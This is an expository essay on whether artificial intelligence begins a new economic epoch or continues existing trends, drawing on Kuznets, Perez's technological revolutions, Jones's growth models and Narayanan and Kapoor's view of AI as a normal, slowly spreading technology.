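# New technological epoch or long trend: how to tell them apart, and where AI fits

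## What separates an epoch from a long trend

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether it opens a new period of economic history or continues an existing trend. Some hold both positions. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025), for example, treats AI as both an extension of fifty years of computing and a potential rupture with the past. The disagreement is partly about facts, but it also arises because words such as "epoch", "revolution" and "megatrend" have no agreed meanings.

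A technological epoch is a period whose economic structure differs in kind from that of the period before it. Output grows at a different rate, a different input limits production, and people organise their work differently. A megatrend, such as urbanisation or digitisation, is a large change in one direction that continues for decades while that structure stays the same.

The size of a change alone does not show whether it is an epoch or a long trend. An ageing population can strain a whole continent's pensions, hospitals and public finances without changing how its economy produces things. The Industrial Revolution, by contrast, raised measured productivity only slightly in its first decades. Someone can therefore consistently expect AI to have very large effects without expecting them to break with the past.

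### Megatrends

The American futurist John Naisbitt coined the word "megatrend" in his 1982 book *Megatrends*. In a later book, he described megatrends as large social, economic, political and technological changes that influence people for "between seven and ten years, or longer", as quoted in *Trends und Megatrends als Ansatz der modernen Zukunftsforschung* by the German futures researcher Edgar Göll. Naisbitt's original list of ten began with the move from an industrial to an information society. It also included the moves from a national to a world economy, from centralisation to decentralisation and from representative to participatory democracy.

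Marilyn Block, in *Megatrends*, describes how the Naisbitt Group found these trends by reading several hundred local American newspapers a week. The space a paper gives to news hardly changes, so a new subject has to push out an old one, and the firm used each subject's changing share of that space to measure what society cared about. By its count, environmental stories overtook civil rights in 1973. The method measures public attention, which can change a lot while work in factories and offices stays the same. Futures Garden's *Megatrends*, a thesis chapter that draws on Richard Slaughter's 1993 critique of Naisbitt, also objects that the term "megatrend" still has no theoretical foundation and that its users mostly extrapolate from present signals.

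Later futures researchers tried to tighten the definition of a megatrend. Göll lists six features. A megatrend lasts at least 15 years before it peaks (some say 30), affects most areas of life, and reaches the whole world, though at different speeds. It survives temporary setbacks, has a direction, and strengthens or weakens other megatrends. Other sources give different durations. The European Commission's *What is the Megatrends Hub* expects megatrends to keep their influence "for a few decades", while *Our Future World*, a report by Naughtin, Hajkowicz and colleagues for the Australian science agency CSIRO, allows "years or decades".

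All of these definitions allow a megatrend to include a change of economic structure. Another writer would call Naisbitt's move from industrial to information society a change of epoch. *Global Megatrends and the Implications for our Futures* (Rostami-Tabar and Madden, 2026) lists AI among 25 megatrends and compares it to electricity and the internet in the same entry. Calling AI a megatrend in the futurists' sense therefore does little to show whether it marks a new epoch. The term contrasts with "epoch" only in the narrower sense given above, a change within a structure that persists.

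### Economic epochs

Invention is as old as civilisation, but the prize committee of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out in *Sustained economic growth through technological progress* (2025) that the kind of growth innovation now drives in the advanced countries is recent.

In his Nobel lecture, *Modern Economic Growth*, the economist Simon Kuznets (1971) based a definition of "epoch" on that contrast. He defined an epochal innovation as a major breakthrough in human knowledge that becomes a dominant source of growth over a long period and spreads to a substantial part of the world. An economic epoch is the period such an innovation marks out, together with the distinctive kind of growth it generates. Kuznets treated the time since the late eighteenth century as one epoch and suggested that its epochal innovation was the use of modern science as the basis of technology. On this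 account, the epochal innovation is broader than any machine, and the steam engine and the electric motor are products of it.

Kuznets listed six characteristics of the modern epoch:

- Output per person and population both grow fast.
- Productivity, meaning output per unit of all inputs, grows fast too.
- Production shifts quickly from farming to industry and then to services, and from personal enterprises to impersonal firms.
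- Society and its beliefs change, with urbanisation and secularisation as the obvious cases.
- The developed countries reach out to the rest of the world through better transport and communication.
- The new kind of growth nevertheless spreads incompletely. In 1971 Kuznets counted barely a quarter of the world's population inside it.

Output per person in the developed countries rose by almost 2% a year in the modern period, which multiplies it about fivefold in a century. Kuznets could only conjecture the earlier rate, but estimates for Western Europe from the early Middle Ages onward suggested it was about a tenth of the modern one. At that pace, output per person grows by roughly a fifth in a century.

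### General-purpose technologies

The term "general-purpose technology" fits awkwardly between "epoch" and "long trend." The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave it its standard definition in 1995, with three properties. The technology is pervasive, so most sectors come to use it. It keeps improving, which lowers costs for its users. It also prompts further invention in the sectors that adopt it, as the electric motor did when manufacturers built washing machines and power tools around it. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) gives the example of a better bread oven, which, by contrast, only makes bakers more effective.

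These properties describe how a technology spreads and what it stimulates, but they do not determine what happens to the structure of the economy. Some general-purpose technologies have marked a new epoch and others have not. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) puts electricity and the internal combustion engine on a lower level of change than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Electricity altered nearly every part of daily life, but measures of human well-being such as income and health did not change as sharply as they did with the Industrial Revolution. The paper quotes the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who called the Industrial Revolution "a phase transition in economic history". But general-purpose technologies also appeared near the start of both revolutions, with the domestication of plants in the agricultural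 and steam power in the industrial.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave open why steam led to so much more change than electricity did. They doubt that any single technology has ever produced change on the larger scale, and point to clusters of technologies acting together with other social forces. They also note that withdrawing electricity today would probably kill a catastrophic number of people, and that nuclear weapons, which are not a general-purpose technology, changed war permanently. Irreversible change is common to all these cases, so it cannot be what distinguishes an epoch.

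Kishtainy uses the words differently, assigning each of three industrial revolutions its own general-purpose technology (steam, electricity, then information and communications technology) and suggesting that AI may bring a fourth revolution. In that scheme, a new general-purpose technology is almost by definition a new revolution. The stricter usage separates the two. *The impact of artificial intelligence* (Garfinkel, 2023) also separates them, arguing that AI is already emerging as a general-purpose technology and could also become a revolutionary one if it replaced human labour in most domains.

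### Level effects, growth effects and acceleration

The difference has a simple quantitative form. Plot the natural logarithm of output against time, and steady growth appears as a straight line:

ln y = a + g·t

Here y is output, t is time in years, a sets the height of the line, and g, its slope, is the growth rate.

A level effect raises a. Suppose a technology adds 20% to output and takes 20 years to spread. The logarithm of 1.2 is about 0.182, so the line climbs an extra 0.182 over those 20 years, which raises annual growth by about 0.9 percentage points. After that, the technology adds nothing to growth. The economy stays 20% larger than it would have been, on a line parallel to the old one.

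A growth effect raises g itself. The extra 0.9 points continue after year 20, and the gap to the old line widens without end.

With accelerating growth, g rises as output rises, and the line curves upward. In the simplest case g is proportional to y, so an economy that starts at 2% growth reaches 4% when output has doubled and 8% when it has doubled again. The first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third 6.25, so the formula gives infinite output in year 50. No real economy can follow it that far, so some other limit has to take over first. Kuznets described a related feedback, in which the mass use of new technology funds research and gives it better tools, but the growth rates in his 1971 lecture are high and sustained rather than explosive.

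The table compares the cases for an economy that starts at 100 and would otherwise grow at 2% a year.

| Year | No new technology | Level effect | Growth effect | Accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 149 | 179 | 179 | 167 |
| 40 | 223 | 267 | 320 | 500 |
| 60 | 332 | 398 | 574 | no finite value |

At year 20, output is the same under the level effect and the growth effect, and lower in the accelerating economy. An observer with twenty years of excellent output data could not tell which of the first two paths the economy was on. Their output diverges only after the technology has finished spreading, so telling them apart earlier requires knowing something about the mechanism.

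Successive level effects can also sustain growth. If a technology that raised output by 20% arrived every 20 years, each taking over as the gains from the last ran out, annual growth would be 0.9 percentage points higher for as long as such technologies kept arriving. Much of the steady growth of the modern epoch may consist of such overlapping gains. In that case, electricity could have been indispensable to twentieth-century growth without raising the growth rate, because it replaced the fading contribution of steam.

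For g to rise permanently, such technologies would have to arrive more quickly. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2021) argues in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* that the essence of the Industrial Revolution was the "invention of a new method of invention", not rapid productivity growth in the short run. Kishtainy thinks AI is also such a method, because it offers new ways of coming up with ideas. If that is right, AI's effect on research matters more to whether it starts a new epoch than its effect on office work, even if the effect on office work shows up in the statistics sooner.

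### Three kinds of evidence

The most direct evidence of a new epoch would be a lasting change in the growth rate of output per person or of productivity, which statisticians call a structural break. A small lasting rise would count as a growth effect but not as an epoch. In Kuznets's modern epoch, which has lasted two centuries, the growth rate of output per person rose about tenfold.

Evidence about which input limits production concerns causes, and it may become available earlier. An input is limiting when more of it would raise output a lot and more of anything else would raise it only a little. Land was the limiting input in farming economies because it supplied food, animal feed and most of the fuel. Large-scale use of coal loosened that limit. Human labour, skill and inventiveness have been scarce since then, and Kuznets noted that modern technology leans strongly towards inventions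 that save labour. A technology that made the scarce input abundant would change the economy's structure before the change was plain in national accounts, though it might only move the limit elsewhere. Kishtainy, reporting work by William Nordhaus, observes that much of the economy is physical, and that AI would have to learn to poach eggs, cut hair and soothe toddlers before it could take over completely.

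The last kind of evidence is change in how work, daily life and the state are organised. Steam and electric power needed large plants, which Kuznets argued were incompatible with family enterprise, illiteracy and slavery, all of which had been common even in the richer countries. Farming employed 53.5% of American workers in 1870 and less than 7% in 1960. Changes on that scale lower the social position of whole groups, including farmers and small producers, and Kuznets saw the national state as central to settling the conflicts that followed. This evidence is hard to interpret because every general-purpose technology reorganises something. Steam moved workers into factories, electricity changed the layout of production lines, and computers reshaped administration. Reorganisation counts towards an epoch when it reaches most of the workforce and the institutions around it.

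A technology can score differently on the three criteria. Electricity, for example, scores high on organisation and much lower on the growth record. A full change of epoch would show in all three. When only one has changed, it is more accurate to say which one than to argue over whether to call it a new epoch.

### Nesting and hindsight

An epoch contains shorter trends and is itself part of longer ones. Kuznets saw one epoch in the period since the late eighteenth century. Kishtainy sees three industrial revolutions, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone list five, drawing on Robert Ayres and on Carlota Perez, who groups related technologies and industries into "technological revolutions". These counts are compatible because they reflect different levels of detail. Kuznets acknowledged that modern growth "continues many older trends, if in greatly accelerated form", and that distinguishing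 epochs is "a complicated intellectual choice". Some economic historians go further and question the whole notion of revolutionary change, according to EH.net's review of Kuznets's 1966 book *Modern Economic Growth*.

Whether urbanisation counts as a single slow trend or as one of the marks of the industrial epoch depends on whether we view it over ten millennia or two centuries. Rostami-Tabar and Madden trace it back to 10,000 BCE. Göll starts with Mesopotamia more than five thousand years ago, but reserves the word "megatrend" for the last two or three decades, when the process became global and much stronger.

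A claim that AI does or does not begin an epoch is incomplete unless it specifies for whom and over how many years. Friedrich Engels observed hand-loom weavers in mid-nineteenth-century Manchester working 18-hour days for collapsing wages. The power loom had ended their way of life, whatever was happening to national output. Yet more than a century later, most of the world's population had still not entered the modern epoch.

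The other difficulty is that historians date epochs with knowledge that contemporaries lack. Kishtainy reports Crafts's finding that the gains from steam came only after 1830, because steam-powered sectors were at first too small a part of the economy to affect the total. An economist with perfect statistics in 1820 would have had good grounds for calling steam overrated. It is just as easy to see a new epoch too early. In a 1971 lecture, Kuznets wondered whether the expansion into space was "a precursor of a new economic epoch", and whether the fast growth of the previous two decades reflected a new potential in science or only recovery from depression and war. Space has not yet transformed the economy, and the fast growth ended within a few years of the lecture. Kuznets thought such surprises were inherent in innovation, since nobody in the 1920s could have foreseen that the passenger car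 would lead to the suburb and then to the financial troubles of the inner city.

Anyone judging AI in 2026 faces the same difficulty, and the main positions differ chiefly in which evidence they trust in the meantime. Some see AI as the continuation of a trend. The American think tank ITIF, for example, in *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025), rejects the belief that AI signals an entirely new phase of human history. Others regard AI as a new general-purpose technology and expect its broad effects to arrive slowly because, as Garfinkel argues, frictions and barriers have usually spread such transformations out over time. A third group expects AI to begin a new epoch, because machines able to do most human work, including research, would remove the limit that human labour has placed on growth.

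## The case that AI continues a trend already under way

Two groups of scholars give detailed reasons for treating AI as a continuation of an existing trend. Historians of technology in the tradition of the economist Joseph Schumpeter see it as a late stage of the computing revolution that began in the 1970s. Some growth economists point out that none of the great inventions since 1870 raised the long-run US growth rate, and suggest that AI may only keep that rate from falling. The historians argue from how technologies fit together and the economists from the growth rate, so one argument could be wrong even if the other is right.

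### A revolutionary technology inside an older revolution

Carlota Perez (2024), in *What Is AI's Place in History?*, expects AI to transform or eliminate many industries and to create new ones. She calls it a revolutionary technology but not a technological revolution, because in her view no single technology can be one, however powerful it is. She reserves that term for a "strongly interrelated constellation of technical innovations" that drives decades of development across the whole economy. Such a cluster usually includes a cheap input that almost every industry can use, often a fuel or a material. It also brings new products and processes, and a new infrastructure that makes transport or communication faster, more reliable and much cheaper.

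Perez counts five technological revolutions since the 1770s. The table combines her dates with the inputs, infrastructures and financial bubbles listed in *Second Machine Age or Fifth Technological Revolution? (Part 2)* (Perez, 2017).

| Revolution | Start | Cheap input | New infrastructure | Bubble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | 1770s | none named | canals | canal mania, 1790s |
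| Steam and railways | 1830s | coal | national railways, telegraph | railway mania, 1840s |
| Steel, electricity and heavy engineering | 1870s | steel | transcontinental railways, ocean shipping and telegraph | southern-hemisphere investments, 1880s–90s |
| Oil, the automobile and mass production | 1910s | oil, electricity, plastics | highways, airports, power and telephone networks | US stock market, 1920s |
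| Information and communications technology | 1970s | microelectronics | internet | Nasdaq, 1990s; easy-money boom, 2000s |

Each revolution spreads in two periods, installation and deployment. During installation, which lasts 20 to 30 years or more, investors fund competing new technologies and companies, old industries decline, and a bubble forms and bursts. A recession or slow growth follows, which Perez calls the turning point. It has lasted from two to thirteen years or more, and ends when governments restrain finance and steer investment towards wider uses of the new technology. Deployment then takes about two decades, and its benefits reach most of the economy in what she calls a golden age. Henry Ford's assembly line dates from 1913, for example, but mass production reached its full extent only after 1945, when suburbs, highways and the welfare state created steady demand for cars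 and household appliances.

Perez argues that AI belongs to the fifth revolution because it depends on the internet, which depends on powerful microprocessors. All three technologies mechanise mental work. The microprocessor brought the revolution's first stage, the internet brought its second, and AI, robotics and networked devices may together bring a third. In October 2025, she still described AI as "the latest addition" to information technology when she spoke to Lebdioui (2025) in *A Conversation with Carlota Perez*.

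In the same interview she said that a set of technologies makes a revolution when it raises productivity and cuts costs across the economy, when the skills needed for each technology help with the others, and when it provides a new infrastructure that widens markets. Green technology does not meet the second condition, because expertise in solar power does not make anyone an expert in wind. AI shares skills with microelectronics, software and the internet, but those technologies already form the fifth revolution.

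Her main parallel is with plastics. In the 1930s chemical companies began to produce polystyrene, nylon and synthetic rubber on an industrial scale. These materials soon entered every industry from textiles to construction, made many skills obsolete and ruined several countries that had depended on exporting natural materials. Yet they were part of a mass-production revolution that was already two decades old. Similarly, Bessemer steel replaced brittle iron in the 1860s, in the middle of the railway age, and later became the central input of the next revolution.

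Electricity is the most telling of Perez's cases. It lit the cities, ran the tramways that let them spread, and freed factory machines from a central source of power. But generators and long-distance cables needed cheap steel, so she treats electrical engineering as one branch of the steel and heavy-engineering revolution, alongside chemicals and shipbuilding. Electricity later became a cheap input to the mass-production revolution too. Her scheme therefore doesn't count electricity, the standard example of a technology that transformed an economy, as a revolution of its own. In the same way, AI could change life as much as electricity did and still be part of a revolution already under way.

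The argument from dependence is weaker than the parallels suggest. Computers rely on electricity at least as completely as electricity relied on steel, yet Perez puts steel and electricity in the same revolution and counts computing as a new one. Her definition must separate the two cases by something other than dependence, and the obvious candidates are that microelectronics became a cheap input in its own right and that the internet was a new infrastructure. Today's AI runs on microelectronics and reaches its users over the internet, which supports her view that it belongs to the computing revolution. Someone who disagreed could answer that machine reasoning, sold by the unit at a falling price, is itself a new input for almost every industry. Perez also thinks AI could help prepare a sixth revolution, perhaps in combination with biotechnology and new materials, much as the computers of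 the 1950s and 1960s were forerunners of a revolution that had not yet begun.

### Two machine ages or five revolutions

Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology divide industrial history into only two ages in their 2014 book *The Second Machine Age*. In the first, which began with steam, machines replaced human and animal muscle. In the second, which they saw beginning as they wrote, machines replace brain power. Perez (2016) recounts in *Second Machine Age or Fifth Technological Revolution? (Part 1)* that they based the importance of steam on the historian Ian Morris's long-run estimates of population and social development, which barely rise for millennia and then shoot upwards. They argued that replacing brain power is a leap of equal size. To explain why it came only after decades of computing, they used the old story of the chessboard on which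 each square holds twice as many grains of rice as the one before, so that the quantities become astonishing only on the second half of the board.

Perez (2017), in *Second Machine Age or Fifth Technological Revolution? (Part 3)*, agrees with them that earlier leaps in productivity came from replacing muscle and that the present one comes from replacing brain power. The two schemes can be combined, with her first four revolutions making up the first machine age and the fifth beginning the second. But she thinks it is too early to judge how much this break will matter, because the next revolution may come from biotechnology or nanotechnology and replace something else.

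Perez argues that Brynjolfsson and McAfee mistook an advanced stage of computing, with robotics and AI, for a beginning. They wrote that the key building blocks were already in place and that change was about to accelerate. To Perez, this describes the turning point of every earlier revolution, when the technology has been installed but its widest uses are still to come. Visitors to London's Great Exhibition of 1851 also felt that a new world was beginning, although the railway age was already two decades old. She thinks the sequence recurs because of how people and institutions behave under capitalism. Managers cling to methods that have worked for them, while financiers, who are not tied to any particular product, can move their money to newcomers.

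She also argues that her finer division is more useful. If a second machine age has just begun, the only comparable period is the start of the Industrial Revolution in England, and there is little to learn from a single case. If computing is at its turning point, governments can study the 1840s, the 1890s and the 1930s. This is a good reason to hope that she is right, but it is not evidence that she is, because we might still be living in a period with only one precedent.

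Both sides group AI with computers, so their dispute matters less for AI than it first appears. They disagree about whether computing as a whole is the fifth in a series or the second. All five of Perez's revolutions fall within Kuznets's single modern epoch, so placing AI in the fifth does not settle whether that revolution has begun a new epoch.

### Whether the theory of long surges can be tested

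Perez's work grew out of long-wave theory, which holds that capitalist economies speed up and slow down over cycles of about 50 or 60 years. *Technological Innovation and Long Waves* (Rosenberg and Frischtak, 1984) sets out four conditions that any such theory must meet if it attributes the cycles to innovation.

- **Causality:** it must explain how changes in innovation produce swings in investment and output.
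- **Timing:** invention, first commercial use, diffusion and investment must take the right lengths of time to generate waves of the observed length.
- **Economy-wide effects:** the innovations must be large enough, or closely enough linked, to move total output as well as their own industries.
- **Recurrence:** something within the economy must start the sequence again each time, or the waves are a series of accidents.

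*Technological innovation and long waves* (Rosenberg, 2009, a reprint) accepts that growth varies a great deal over long periods, but questions whether the variation is anything more than random events added together.

Perez gave up the term "long waves", along with the idea of regular upswings and downswings in output, and writes instead of "great surges of development". The statistical tests used on long waves therefore don't apply to her theory, but this also removes the most direct way to show that it is wrong. Rosenberg and Frischtak's conditions still apply to her revised theory.

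She told Lebdioui that revolutions recur because the industries of each one mature at about the same time, so their markets fill up and their profits shrink together. Investors then look for something radically new, and their money pays for the next installation. The mechanism is plausible, though only four completed cases support it. Her definition of a revolution includes economy-wide effects, so a cluster of inventions that lacked them would not count as one.

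Timing is the hardest problem for Perez's view. By her dates, successive revolutions began roughly 60, 40, 40 and 60 years apart. The fifth is now about 55 years old, so a sixth could begin about now, with AI as the natural candidate. John Battelle, in *Is AI the "Big Bang" or Merely a "Turning Point"?*, notes that most observers of the technology industry, himself included, had assumed that the internet revolution was already well into deployment. If so, AI looks like the next revolution. Battelle nevertheless sides with Perez, because AI may finally put the internet's mass of data to general use.

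Carlota Perez says the fifth revolution has not yet had its golden age. People who use her theory have been expecting one for a long time. In 2002 the economist W. Brian Arthur, quoted on her website, wrote that it "has yet to come". In 2017 strategy+business' *Are We on the Verge of a New Golden Age?* suggested that the malaise that began in 2007 might be about to end. In 2024 Perez placed the world on "the threshold of a golden age", and in 2025 she told Lebdioui that both the installation period and the turning point were the longest on record. Her dates for past golden ages are also imprecise. In the 2025 interview she dated the Belle Époque, the golden age of steel, from 1871 to 1914, but in 2017 she said it emerged in the late 1890s.

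Critics therefore charge that the theory can't be refuted, because the length of a revolution can be stretched. Any boom would count as the golden age, and the lack of one would only mean that the turning point is still going on. Perez can reply that she never promised a date. In her account, technology opens a range of possibilities, and political choices determine which one happens. The shift to deployment stalled because governments rescued finance with cheap money after the crashes of 2000 and 2008 without changing how it operated. This conditional forecast is testable only if someone states beforehand which reforms would be enough.

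The AI investment boom is also hard to fit into Carlota Perez's sequence of bubble, crash, turning point and deployment. In 2017 she identified the bubbles of the fifth revolution as those of the 1990s and 2000s. The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025), a column reprinted from the Financial Times, puts AI in a "manic installation phase" and quotes her as saying she has "not seen a golden age happening without a crash". A third bubble so long after the turning point began, with its own building programme, could be a sign that a new revolution is being installed.

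The identity of AI's investors suggests that it continues an existing trend. In earlier changeovers, established firms dismissed the new technology, as canal engineers did with railways and railway magnates did with cars. The Irish Times names Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta as the companies paying for much of AI's infrastructure, and all four are dominant firms of the computing age. OpenAI is a newcomer, but the leaders of the fifth revolution have generally embraced AI, as one would expect if it extends what they already do.

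To count as a new technological revolution under Perez's definition, AI would need a cheap input and an infrastructure distinct from those of computing, and would need to form a cluster with technologies such as biotechnology whose skills reinforce its own. It would also weigh against her view that AI continues the computing revolution if firms organised on new principles displaced today's technology giants. A broad AI boom without any of the political reforms she considers necessary would count against her too, though it would damage her account of golden ages more than her placing of AI.

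### Inventions that keep growth steady

The economists' version starts from the fact that income per person in the United States has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years. Over that time the country adopted electricity, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. Charles Jones observes in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (2023) that none of them moved growth off that path for long. He suggests that the regular arrival of such inventions may be "precisely what kept the 2% trend going". If so, AI could be the latest such invention, postponing a slowdown for a few more decades.

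For this to make sense, growth must have a tendency to fade. Jones finds one in the way economies produce ideas. Any number of people can use an idea at once, so living standards depend on the total stock of ideas, and that stock depends on how many people are looking for new ones. The search also gets harder as the stock grows. A simple equation captures both points:

g = θ · S / A^β

Here A is the stock of ideas, g is its growth rate, S is the number of researchers, and θ and β are positive constants. If the number of researchers is fixed, g falls as A rises. To keep g steady, S must grow at a rate of β times g.

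Computer chips show the size of the effect. The number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from the 1970s to the 2010s, or grew by about 35% a year. Over the same period, the research effort behind this growth doubled roughly every decade, or grew by about 7% a year, which puts β for chips at about 0.2. Jones reports that by the 2010s each doubling took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the 1970s. A chart of transistor counts shows steady progress but not this increase in research effort.

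He finds something similar in the whole economy. By his rough accounting, of the 2% annual growth since the 1950s, 0.5 percentage points came from rising education, 0.2 from a larger share of people in work, 0.7 from a rising share of effort going into research, and 0.3 from better use of talent and other resources. None of these four sources can keep rising forever. The remaining 0.3 points came from population growth, which is slowing. On these figures, an economy with no new source of growth would eventually slow to 0.3% a year or less.

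Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers at any given task, so growth comes from moving tasks from people to machines. They also estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared, because the tasks still done by hand would have held everything else back. This is the best quantitative support for the view that growth needed a constant supply of new technology just to stay level. The work is preliminary, however, and relies on asking ChatGPT which tasks firms automated in which year, a step the two economists call "heroic".

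In slides for the Hoover Institution (2025), Jones noted that simple models in which more automation always means faster growth are hard to reconcile with the twentieth century, when automation was substantial but growth was stable.

*Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Conversable Economist's summary of Jones's latest article, reports an illustrative calculation in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, about half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by 19%. Spread over 20 years, that is just under 0.9 percentage points a year, about the same as the level effect worked out earlier. The temporary sources of growth in Jones's accounting add up to 1.7 points. If they all ran out together, AI on this scale would make up for only about half of that loss.

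The argument has two weaknesses. The first is that the American series begins in 1870, when the modern epoch was already about a century old. The series misses the rise in growth that Kuznets described and contains no other example of a new epoch beginning, so it is poor evidence that such breaks do not happen.

The other weakness is in the equation. If AI systems can do research, they add to S, and the effect on growth depends on how S then changes. A one-off increase would raise growth temporarily. If machine researchers multiplied just fast enough to offset the slower growth in human ones, the 2% trend would continue. But if a richer economy bought more machine researchers, which made it richer still, growth would accelerate. Electricity and computers also helped researchers, but people were still needed to do the research. The claim that AI will only sustain growth depends on that remaining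 true.

Jones himself does not hold the conclusion that his argument supports. In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Jones (2025) called it the pessimistic case and said he was more persuaded that this time could be different, over 25 years if not over five. Jones (2026) calls faster growth "distinctly possible" in the essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. In a talk with the same title that May, Jones (2026) said AI would change the world "much more" between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

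In Jones's model with Tonetti, growth accelerates even when AI continues the historical pattern, but it reaches only 2.5% by 2075. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the gap between such figures and AI researchers' expectations largely to how seriously each side takes production bottlenecks. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts that automation will come sooner than in even Jones's fastest scenario, with growth of at least 30% by 2040.

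Lasting growth well above 2% would count against the sustaining argument. The threshold is fairly definite, because American growth per person that stayed above 3% through the 2030s would be far ahead of Jones and Tonetti's continuation path. An earlier sign would be research producing more and more ideas while the number of human researchers stayed flat. Slow growth can hardly refute the argument. If growth fell to 1% despite AI, a defender could say it would otherwise have been lower, and only a convincing estimate of growth without AI could settle the question.

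A strong boom would therefore distinguish between the two versions. Perez expects deployment to bring a golden age, so two decades of fast growth followed by a slowdown would fit her theory and count against the economists' view that AI only holds growth at 2%. Steady 2% growth into the 2040s would fit the economists' view, and Perez's golden age would still not have arrived. If growth rose and kept rising, the economists' version would be wrong. Perez might still be right that AI belongs to the computing revolution, but that would no longer be a reason to expect the future to resemble the past.

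## The case that AI is a new general-purpose technology that will spread slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think AI may transform the economy as electricity did, but that the change would take decades. They made this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, a widely discussed essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Unlike Perez and the growth economists, they look at the steps between a laboratory result and a changed economy, and find that something limits the speed of each one.

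### Four stages, each with a speed limit

Invention produces new AI methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation turns those methods into products. People and firms then start to use the products, and eventually organisations, laws and habits change to suit them. The essay calls the last two stages adoption and diffusion. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Narayanan calls them early adoption and adaptation and treats both as parts of diffusion. The table follows the slides.

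| Stage | What changes | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | AI methods and capabilities | Standard tests (benchmarks) | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Innovation | Products | Trials that give some people the tool and others not | Poor reliability; the need to learn from use |
| Early adoption | Individual use | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
| Adaptation | Organisations, laws and norms | Economic statistics | Reorganisation; legal change |

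A model that does well on tests can still make a poor product. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is not answering exam questions, and their clients need that work to be reliable. In a talk for the Internet Archive, Kapoor said that industries such as aviation expect systems to work 99.999% of the time. For a system that is right 90% of the time, meeting that standard means cutting failures from one in ten attempts to one in 100,000, a ten-thousandfold reduction. Errors are more likely in longer jobs. If an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps, gets each step right 90% of the time and nothing catches its mistakes, it will complete ten steps without an error only about 35% of the time.

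Hospitals and other high-stakes users have another reason to wait, because a tool may fail in conditions its developers never tested. A sepsis prediction tool from the software company Epic seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms, according to a passage of the essay quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*.

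Slow adoption also holds back invention. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human in history after about three hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because engineers had to test each version on real roads, collect data and improve the next one. Narayanan argues in a slide presentation that most tasks are unlike chess. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so an AI system has to learn it on the job. New knowledge in medicine or economic policy often requires experiments on people, and societies limit the pace of these experiments.

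After a product is released, people still have to learn what it is good for. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, distinguish deployment, which makes a capability available, from diffusion, which requires people to use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT added "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. Use rose sharply when GPT-5 began choosing the right kind of model automatically. This supports the distinction, but it also shows that better design can quickly remove some barriers to adoption.

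Instant deployment may also explain why AI seems to be arriving faster than the internet did. In the 1990s, households waited years for computers and dial-up connections to become affordable, and learned about the internet in the meantime. A new AI capability reaches everyone at once, so people have to decide straight away whether to use it, and Narayanan and Kapoor think they usually decide not to.

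Adaptation can take longest. Kapoor's example is the dynamo. Factories took about forty years to electrify because owners had to reorganise production around the new technology. He sees a similar problem in software companies today. If AI lets engineers write a hundred times as much code, someone still has to review it and work out what customers want, so the company may need ten times as many product managers. Rules against unlicensed legal practice could also restrict even a chatbot that answered every legal question correctly. Kapoor therefore expects any job losses from AI to take decades.

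Narayanan and Kapoor expect people's habits to change slowly but fairly predictably, but they are less certain that institutions will reform at all. For example, air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

### What "normal" means

The essay counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a "normal" technology can still have large effects. Narayanan and Kapoor have since written that "AI as Technology" might have been a better title. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should control, and they argue against seeing it as something like a separate species, autonomous and perhaps superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people.

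A "normal" technology can also be unpredictable. The spread of AI companions, and of the delusions that some people call "AI psychosis", surprised most observers, while the AI-driven election manipulation that many had forecast did not happen. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, lists other upheavals that are historically normal, including financial bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs and a dangerous early period before regulation catches up.

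Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be gradual even if its capabilities advance rapidly. They say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of their thesis. AI's achievements in mathematics or programming therefore do not refute it unless they also remove the obstacles at the later stages.

They expect work to change a great deal, with more and more of people's jobs consisting of telling AI systems what to do and keeping them under control. Narayanan compares this in his slides with the way the Industrial Revolution redefined work. The Industrial Revolution began the modern epoch by Kuznets's definition, so a technology that is "normal" in this sense could also begin a new epoch. Their account describes how AI's effects will arrive and how long they will take, but leaves open how different the economy will eventually be.

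### Slow effects and small effects

The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar forecast on his blog, Overcoming Bias, because general-purpose technologies have usually taken a long time to change the economy. He expects transformative AI eventually, but thinks a falling population might pause innovation first. This concern is consistent with Jones's equation, in which growth depends on the number of people looking for ideas.

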